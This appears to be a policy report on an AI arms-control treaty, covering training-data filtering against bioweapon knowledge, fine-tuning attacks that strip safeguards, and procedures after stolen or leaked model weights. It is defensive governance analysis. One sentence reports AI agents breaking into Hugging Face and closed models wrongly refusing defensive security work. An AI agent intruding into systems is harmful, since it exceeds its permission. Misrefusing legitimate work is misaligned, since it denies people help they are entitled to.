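The filter starts with a simple program that flags every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In the strict version, the researchers discarded everything it flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training, and the researchers restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

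They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models knew much less about topics related to biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. To imitate an attacker, they trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted this training. Previous safeguards, which were added after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

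That is a real improvement, but the attack was small by a state's standards. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes around 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s at the MIRI draft's assumed speed could do that in 13 minutes, and the post-training cap would allow about 8,000 times as much compute. Collecting enough specialist text may be harder for an attacker than getting the compute, but this would hinder an individual far more than a government with its own laboratories.

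O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, reduced this problem. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. Their models were also small and deliberately weak. The researchers stopped once the unfiltered version answered half of a set of four-choice questions correctly.

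OpenAI's experience is less encouraging. It filtered hazardous text from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. But Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Perhaps halving the data leaves enough to learn from. If a treaty required "filtering" without saying how much, the filtering could easily achieve nothing.

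The duty would at least be checkable, because the draft already gives inspectors supervised access to the data for every run above 10²² FLOP:

> Before any training run that a party must report, the developer removes text on the listed weapons topics from the training data. Inspectors test a sample of the remaining data and may withhold approval if more of this text is left than the annex permits.

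Filtering probably suits narrow factual knowledge best. Few people would use a general-purpose model that couldn't program because its developer wanted to make it worse at hacking.

### Whether to stop before a dangerous model exists

Scher and colleagues would rather stop training before a dangerous model is finished. An assessment can show that a finished model is too dangerous for anyone to have, but by then its weights exist and somebody may steal them.

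Scher and colleagues would rather set the training limit too low than too high, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities. If the limit is too low, the parties lose some useful models but can raise it later. A limit that is too high may let them create weights that can't be recalled, and they will then have to control inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. Waiting also gives chips time to spread and governments time to build secret data centres.

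Leaks strengthen this argument, because the controls on inference that would become necessary fail once outsiders hold a copy. Daley notes that a regime that discovers a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training and consequences that the parties agree in advance. The MIRI draft lets the technical body pause a declared run if the model starts showing worrying abilities. Even a pause may come late, because developers save copies throughout training and each one is a working model.

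The argument also depends on the dangerous model not having been built yet. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use alone to bring superintelligence much closer. Negotiators would have to make that judgment again for today's models. If today's models are that capable, limits on training would no longer be enough, even if no weights had leaked.

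Defenders of open weights object that an agreement that stopped training and restricted publication would leave most countries dependent on the two that wrote it, the United States and China. Gomes cites figures showing that only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. Most other countries can't train an advanced model, but they can download one and adapt it to their own languages and institutions. This objection would matter in any negotiation. Özcan and colleagues report that 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI in a declaration at a Paris summit in February 2025, though the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

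Gomes also argues that DeepSeek produced R1 despite American export restrictions, which suggests that one country's controls cannot keep strong models scarce. This is good evidence against acting alone, but weaker evidence against a limit enforced by both the United States and China. The complaint about fairness is harder to answer. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) tried to address a similar complaint by promising its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could offer supervised access to models and chips, but a country that wants independence may not consider this a fair exchange.

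Other critics would put the effort into defence. Better-protected computer systems, for example, reduce the harm from a leaked model whoever has it, and checking that they work does not require inspecting data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defence wins in the end, as it may in cybersecurity, attackers could do great damage before defenders repair every important system.

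Their reply shows that defence may be insufficient, but defence is still necessary. Stopping earlier can't recover models that are already public, and defence may be the only measure that has much effect against an individual who runs one at home. The two approaches differ mainly in how much useful AI they would have the world give up, possibly for decades, to avoid relying on defences that don't yet exist.

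### Limits that tighten after a confirmed loss

If weights leak anyway, the parties will need stricter limits quickly. The MIRI draft has no automatic response, so they would have to negotiate one in the middle of a crisis. They could settle the first step in advance:

> When the verification panel confirms that the weights of a controlled model have left their owner's control, the limit for undeclared clusters falls to 8 H100-equivalents and 640 GB of memory within seven days. Parties then update their chip registers every 30 days. These limits remain for two years unless the Executive Council agrees to end them sooner.

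| Change | What it would achieve | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing limit falls from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents | The largest undeclared cluster needs 146 days instead of 73 to reach the post-training cap | Owners who ignore the limit |
| Memory limit falls from 1,280 to 640 GB | A trillion-weight model stored at 8 bits per weight no longer fits | The same model at 4 bits |
| Register updates every 30 days instead of every 90 | A party has less time to remove chips and return them unnoticed | In 30 days, 39 H100s could still reach the cap |

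This list omits the post-training cap because lowering it would restrict what people do in declared data centres but would not slow a hidden cluster. A hidden cluster would take longer to perform a given amount of training only if it had fewer or slower chips.

Numerical limits are common in arms control. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A limit that changes automatically after a particular event is less common, and most disputes would be over whether the event had happened. Daley recalls that in 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Both figures reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than the science of detecting explosions, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. A government that dislikes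 the stricter AI limits could likewise keep asking for better proof of the leak.

The parties should therefore decide beforehand what counts as proof that weights have been lost. They might accept an admission by the owner, or a copy found outside registered sites if it passes a lineage test with an agreed error rate. Daley suggests that jointly trusted experts test detection methods against agreed threats, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. That would make it harder to invent a new technical objection each time, though political disputes would remain.

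Automatic tightening also gives owners a reason to hide a loss, because admitting it brings stricter limits on them. Another drawback is that the legal limit can change in a week, but the draft's timetable allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Parties that might need the lower limit should register groups of 8 to 16 chips from the beginning, even if nobody inspects them until there is a leak.

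### A power to act at once

No list of automatic steps can cover every leak. Article III of the draft therefore lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, immediately change the training limits, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it.

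Either country can veto that approval, so one that had stolen the weights could wait for the measures to lapse. The draft also gives each member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but it is unclear whether a member could use it during the 30 days.

The power is too narrow for a leaked model, too. It would allow the Director-General to shrink the permitted clusters, but not to restrict publication or to require permission before a declared data centre runs a particular model. A revised clause could extend the power and reverse what happens when the members disagree:

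> The Director-General may also order declared data centres to stop running a named controlled model, and may suspend the publication of models derived from it. Any urgent change lasts for 30 days. If the verification panel confirms a loss in that time, the change continues until all members of the Executive Council agree to end it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows technical changes with less approval than amendments need. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals goes further by letting its parties tighten existing controls through a decision that binds them all without new ratification.

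The revised clause would still give a lot of power to one official. It would also let either government keep an emergency measure in place for years, perhaps because the measure does more harm to the other country's companies. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept that without a final expiry date. They would then have to choose a date late enough for the measure to be useful but early enough for both governments to accept.

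### Review and withdrawal

The draft schedules a review conference every three years, compared with every five under the NPT. Scher and colleagues concede that three years may be too long. At the rate of progress they assume, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability would fall 27-fold between conferences. A confirmed loss of weights should trigger an extra review within weeks, and the parties should have to attend it before any of them cites the leak as a reason to leave the agreement.

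The MIRI draft allows a party to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and a major theft of weights would fit that description well. The phrase is standard in arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses it with 90 days' notice and the NPT with three months, while the MIRI draft requires a year. During that year, the departing state must hand over its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues found nothing comparable in earlier withdrawal clauses.

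Nuclear history suggests that such clauses restrain a determined state only weakly. North Korea left the NPT, then tested a weapon in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not end its programme. The United States withdrew from the INF treaty in 2019, saying that Russia was violating it.

With AI, a departing state has an extra advantage. Inspectors can count warheads and watch workers dismantle them, and a state that has given up its warheads has to build new ones. A state that surrenders every large cluster can still keep a copy of each model it has made, bought or stolen, and run it again as soon as it obtains chips. A year's notice gives other governments time to respond, but it also gives the departing state time to make copies. The agreement can at least prevent the state from claiming that it is then free to use them as it likes:

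> A state that withdraws remains bound by its duties concerning every controlled model it held while a party. It may not publish or transfer the weights, and it must let inspectors keep checking any site where it runs them.

The closest precedent is the UN Security Council's decision to impose sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, even though the country had already left the NPT. Obligations are hard to enforce after a state leaves an agreement, so Scher and colleagues list stronger options. The United States and China could each install switches that permanently disable the other's large clusters. New chips could require licences that several governments must keep renewing, or the parties could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party withdrew. All these measures act on chips, so they would still work against a state that had kept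 the model weights. They wouldn't affect older servers that the state had never declared.

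## What to do when a loss is suspected

Clauses that tighten an agreement after a confirmed loss have no effect until somebody reports the loss and somebody else confirms it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no procedure for lost weights, but it sets deadlines for answering an accusation and for opening a suspected site to inspectors. The table builds on those deadlines. Times marked "draft" come from the treaty text, and the others are suggestions that negotiators would need to test.

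| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The developer tells its government, which tells the technical body | 24 hours each | Reasonable suspicion |
| Confirm the file | Verification panel | 3 days | A copy that passes a hash check or lineage test, or records showing that a whole file left |
| Find who holds it and how far it has spread | The panel, hosting sites and intelligence agencies | First findings in 7 days | Download, chip and payment records, and human sources |
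| Take temporary measures | Director-General | At once, for up to 30 days (draft) | A credible report |
| Inspect | The Executive Council orders it and the host state opens the site | Access within 24 hours (draft) | Credible information about a particular site |
| Decide on lasting changes | Executive Council | Before the 30 days end | The panel's findings |
| Return to normal | Director-General | 7 days after the panel rejects the alarm | An innocent explanation, or nothing to support the report |

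The steps will overlap. For example, temporary measures should fit what the panel has learned, but the Director-General can't always wait a week for the panel's findings.

### Reporting a suspected loss

The developer's 24 hours should start when it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, because it may never get proof. The EU's data protection law works roughly this way, giving companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data once they know of it. California's law on frontier AI, as passed in 2025, requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and it allows 15 days. If a treaty required reports only after injuries, other governments could go on trusting a failed containment system for years.

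A government that reports a theft admits that its security failed, alerts the thief, and may face stricter limits. If it stays silent, it avoids all this, and much of the harm falls on the other parties, who go on relying on checks that no longer cover every copy.

Suppose a government would lose 10 units of whatever it cares about by reporting a theft, and 30 if others caught it concealing the theft. It would do better to report only if it expected the chance of exposure to be above one in three. If the chance is 5%, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 200 to make reporting the better choice. If the agreement cut the loss from reporting from 10 to 1, a penalty of just over 20 would be enough. Reducing what governments lose by reporting is therefore probably more effective than threatening harsher penalties, particularly against a great power that could ignore them.

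An AI agreement could promise that a party which reports a suspected loss within 48 hours faces no penalty for the security failure itself. A party that concealed a loss could lose its vote on the measures that follow. American aviation has a similar rule for prompt reporting. A pilot who accidentally breaks a regulation and reports it within 10 days to a confidential system run by NASA normally avoids a fine or a suspended licence, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations.

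Employees who report a loss need protection too. The draft by Scher and colleagues cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop someone from revealing a violation, and treats retaliation as itself a violation. But neither losing weights nor hiding the loss violates the draft, so an engineer who exposed a concealed theft might have no protection. Adding a duty to report losses would fix this without changing the whistleblower rules.

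Confidential reporting is harder to arrange. The draft's technical body must share everything it receives with the United States and China, so if either country were the thief, it would learn within hours that the owner had noticed. The panel could withhold the details of the break-in for an agreed period and tell the parties only which checks to stop trusting. Both governments would have to accept that the panel might keep information from them for a few weeks.

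### What nuclear reporting achieved

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify, directly or through the IAEA, any country that a radioactive release might affect, and to give the time, place and nature of the accident.

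The Convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106, and wind studies pointed to the southern Urals as the source. Russia denied an accident there, and no other state reported one. Other countries still knew there had been a release, because radiation crosses borders and instruments can measure it. The theft of a file leaves no such trace, so a government that hides one takes a smaller risk than the Soviet Union did.

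The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, set up in 1995, is closer to what an AI agreement would need. More than 140 states voluntarily report nuclear and other radioactive material that has been lost, stolen or found where it shouldn't be. Each state reports through a named contact, and the public sees little beyond totals. The database holds over 4,000 incidents since 1993, and fewer than one in ten are confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use. The rest include thefts for scrap metal and misplaced radioactive sources. This mix probably makes states more willing to report, because filing a report isn't very embarrassing.

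A similar database for AI could accept reports of failed break-ins, missing drives and unexplained network traffic as well as confirmed thefts. As with the nuclear database, nobody would know what states had left out. Recovering a stolen radioactive source ends the danger from it, but recovering a drive accounts for only one copy of the weights, and there may be others.

### Confirming the file and tracing it

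If someone has found a suspected copy, the panel should take it to the owner's site and compare it with the original there, so that the secret weights don't have to leave. A matching hash confirms within minutes that the file is a copy. An altered file needs a lineage test, which should also be run against well-known public models, since a hoaxer may have renamed one of them.

Often the panel will have no copy to test, only records of a break-in or of unusual traffic. It then needs a finding between "confirmed" and "rejected", such as "probable", so that it doesn't have to either ignore a serious theft or treat a guess as fact. A "probable" loss could justify extra chip counts and requests for information, but the heavier measures would require confirmation.

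The search for holders should begin before the panel has finished examining the file. Cloud companies and hosting sites delete old records, so the panel should first ask them to keep those records. The developer should close the route the thief used but preserve its own logs, even if it would rather wipe and rebuild its servers.

### Temporary measures

Measures taken on early evidence should be easy to reverse and should first target whatever is most likely to be involved. Without accusing anyone, the Director-General could ask every party to update its chip register immediately, or withhold approval for chip transfers, which already need 14 days' notice under the draft. Shutting down all large data centres would protect against more, but it would be so expensive that parties would stop reporting suspicions that might lead to a shutdown.

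### Asking the suspect

A suspected party should have a chance to explain before anyone demands an inspection. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a party that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within 5 days. They based this rule on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows 10 days.

American and Soviet negotiators created standing commissions for such conversations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the one set up under the 1991 START treaty. Diplomats, officers and technical experts from both sides met several times a year, and either side could call a special session. The commission decided by consensus and kept its discussions confidential, so each government could raise a suspicion without publicly accusing the other. With help from ordinary diplomacy, it settled the disputes that arose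 under the treaty.

Its successor under the New START treaty did less well. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia had not met for a session since October 2021. Russia halted inspections in August 2022. In January 2023 the United States formally accused it of non-compliance, and the next month Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could properly check whether the other did. The treaty expired in February 2026.

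Commissions also work slowly when a government won't admit a fact. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defences forbade it. Moscow took six years to concede the violation. The radar couldn't be copied or moved during that time, but lost weights could be. A commission should therefore meet automatically within a few days of any report of lost weights, so that a party that stays away breaks a rule. The planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents could carry the first report if both governments agree that a theft counts as an incident.

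### Inspections that nobody requests

If the accused party's explanation doesn't satisfy the others, the draft allows a challenge inspection. The host state must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. During those hours, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

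A day is enough time to erase a file or carry it out on a drive, but moving the hardware is harder. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so a site with 1,000 chips would have to move some 16 tonnes of equipment past the watchers. Inspectors should therefore look for chips, power connections and staff to interview, and not count on finding the file.

The greater obstacle is getting the inspection approved. The draft requires consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block a visit to their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

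Even with that rule, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't use such inspections when a great power backs the violator. An accuser also risks embarrassing itself and seeming to clear the suspect if the inspectors find nothing. Demanding an inspection can make matters worse. When the IAEA insisted on a special inspection of two North Korean sites in early 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

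Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose taking the decision to inspect away from governments. An anomaly in the data about computing would trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to make an accusation. The inspection could then be more like a tax audit than a hostile act, and the inspected state's patron would have no decision to veto.

They leave open how to set the triggers. If a country has 4,000 clusters and the trigger wrongly flags 1% of them each year, inspectors would have to make 40 needless visits, twice the draft's annual limit. A state that knows the rule can keep its activity just below the threshold. A rival might plant false data to get inspectors into a sensitive laboratory, or to use up the year's visits before moving its own chips. Much of the data would also come from power companies and cloud providers that the inspected state controls. Finally, a great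 power could refuse an automatic inspection order as easily as any other.

A leaked model that runs on eight chips causes no anomaly in national power or computing data. More useful triggers for an inspection would be a confirmed copy on a server in the country, a gap between the chip register and an inspector's count, or a missed deadline for answering a complaint. A sensible compromise would be to give the state five days to explain the anomaly, and then send inspectors unless the panel accepted the explanation. The state could use the delay to hide evidence, but the delay would also prevent most of the pointless visits.

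### Lasting changes, or none

Once the panel has reported, the Executive Council can require more monitoring, make the violator surrender hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing data centres, and the draft reserves them as a last resort. They apply to efforts to build or deploy superintelligence, so a theft of weights would not by itself justify one. Under the same consensus rule, the Council can't find the United States or China in violation unless that country agrees.

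If the panel rejects the alarm, the Director-General should cancel every temporary measure by a fixed date, release the held chip transfers, and tell the parties why the report was wrong. A government that reported in good faith should face no penalty. Most suspicions will turn out to be mistaken, and a party punished for reporting one will wait until it is certain before reporting again.

### An invented case: a rival state steals a model

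Suppose a developer in Country A discovers on a Monday that 2,000 GB of data has left its network over the past six weeks, at an average of about 550 KB a second. That is the size of its best model, which has a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each. Country A reports the loss by Wednesday.

The panel has no copy to test. Its experts establish that the traffic came from the servers that held the weights, and on Saturday they judge that a loss is probable. The Director-General asks all parties for new chip registers. A week later, a source tells Country A's intelligence service that engineers in Country B are running the model in a warehouse. Country A won't reveal the source, but it can cite resale records showing that 400 H100s reached a company in the same district, and no site there has declared them.

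Country B acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and denies it on the fifth day. Under the draft's present rules, Country B could then veto an inspection if it sat on the Council, and Country A would have to rely on sanctions and diplomacy. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, inspectors would reach the warehouse. If they found 50 servers containing 400 connected chips but no trace of the model, they would still have proved a violation, because 400 chips is 25 times the limit for an undeclared cluster.

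The two governments now have something to bargain over. Country B wants to keep buying chips, avoid sanctions and perhaps avoid public disgrace. Like Country A, it also wants to keep the model from reaching anyone else, because it would then lose its advantage. Country B could surrender the 400 chips, accept more inspections, and promise to run any copy only at monitored sites and never to pass it on. In return, Country A could lift its sanctions and keep the details private.

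Nobody could verify that Country B had deleted the file, so Country A should offer little for a promise to delete it. A deal might also encourage other thieves, which is a reason to make Country B give up more than it gained. Without a deal, though, the file stays with a hostile government that has no incentive to guard it.

### An invented case: a model appears on file-sharing sites

Suppose somebody posts a 500 GB file on a file-sharing network and claims it is a closed model from Country A. Anyone with a 1 Gbit/s connection can download it in 67 minutes and then pass it on.

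The hash doesn't match because whoever posted the file had compressed it to 4 bits per weight. The developer runs a lineage test overnight and reports on Saturday that the file is genuine. The panel repeats the test and confirms the loss on Sunday, which triggers the pre-agreed limits. By then, it is too late to recover the file. The table assumes that the number of complete copies doubles every six hours and that 99% of holders would delete theirs if asked, though 99% is surely too high.

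| Hours after posting | Complete copies | Copies left if 99% of holders delete | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | 0.2 on average | 85% |
| 48 | 256 | 2.6 on average | 8% |
| 72 | 4,096 | 41 on average | Practically zero |

The weights can spread again from a single surviving copy. There is also nobody to negotiate with, because most holders are anonymous and want different things, and a promise from one doesn't bind the others.

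The panel should still ask hosting sites to remove the file during the first hours, if only to slow casual users. After that, the work is mostly defensive. Testers should assume that the model's safeguards are gone and find out the worst it can do. They then warn whoever is exposed, such as software companies or laboratories that make DNA to order.

A general ban on running the leaked model would mostly restrain people who obey bans, including some who do defensive security work. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack. Declared data centres could run the leaked model only for approved defensive work.

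| Measure | One state holds the model | The model is public |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the report confidential | Useful while investigators look for the thief | Pointless, except for details of the break-in |
| Asking hosts to remove copies | Nothing to remove | Slows the spread for hours or days |
| Challenge inspection | Useful if there is a suspected site | Useful only against large undeclared clusters |
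| Bargaining with the holder | Possible | Impossible |
| Giving inspectors a reference copy | Risky, because it creates another target | Safe and helpful |
| Strengthening defences | Useful | The main protection |

A secret theft can become a public leak at any time, through a second thief or a careless employee in Country B. Country A should therefore start the defensive work while the theft is still secret.

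### How the procedure can fail

A party could raise false alarms on purpose to slow a rival's data centres or to see inside them. Good-faith mistakes should go unpunished, so the panel would have to distinguish them from fabrications. Always applying temporary measures to the reporting party as well would make false alarms less attractive, because a government would have to recount its own chips after each one.

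A party might also leak a model deliberately. If an agreement restricts how it can use or sell a controlled model, it could post the weights anonymously, report a theft within the deadline, and argue that restrictions on a public file no longer make sense. Harsh penalties for the owner would deter this, but they would also deter honest victims from reporting. It is better to remove the incentive by keeping the model on the controlled list after it becomes public, and by still forbidding declared data centres from doing anything with it that was forbidden before. A deliberate leak then achieves little, and nobody has to prove intent. The rule puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because people outside the agreement can use the file freely and they can't.

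The process may fail most often because the parties dispute who is to blame. The American accusations of distillation against six Chinese companies, for instance, came from one government and concerned private companies. Under an agreement, someone who saw only that a Chinese model resembled an American one might report a theft of weights when the cause was distillation, or the reverse. The panel should therefore make separate findings on whether weights leaked, who has them, and whether a government was responsible. The parties can then act on a confirmed leak even if they never agree on whether a government was behind it.

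The last danger is that temporary measures become permanent. This is especially likely after weights leak, because an official can always point out that copies may still exist. Renewal dates offer less protection than they seem to. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 expires each year unless the president renews it, and presidents were still renewing it 45 years later.

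The draft's rules for Protective Actions offer a partial remedy. Whoever takes such an action must publish the conditions for ending it, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased or the violator has given up its chips. Inspectors can check both conditions. But the same article also requires the action to stop when "the threat no longer exists", which nobody could ever verify for a copied file. An emergency order after a leak should name conditions that inspectors can confirm, such as a completed chip count or the closure of a particular site, and should end when they are met, even though the file still exists.
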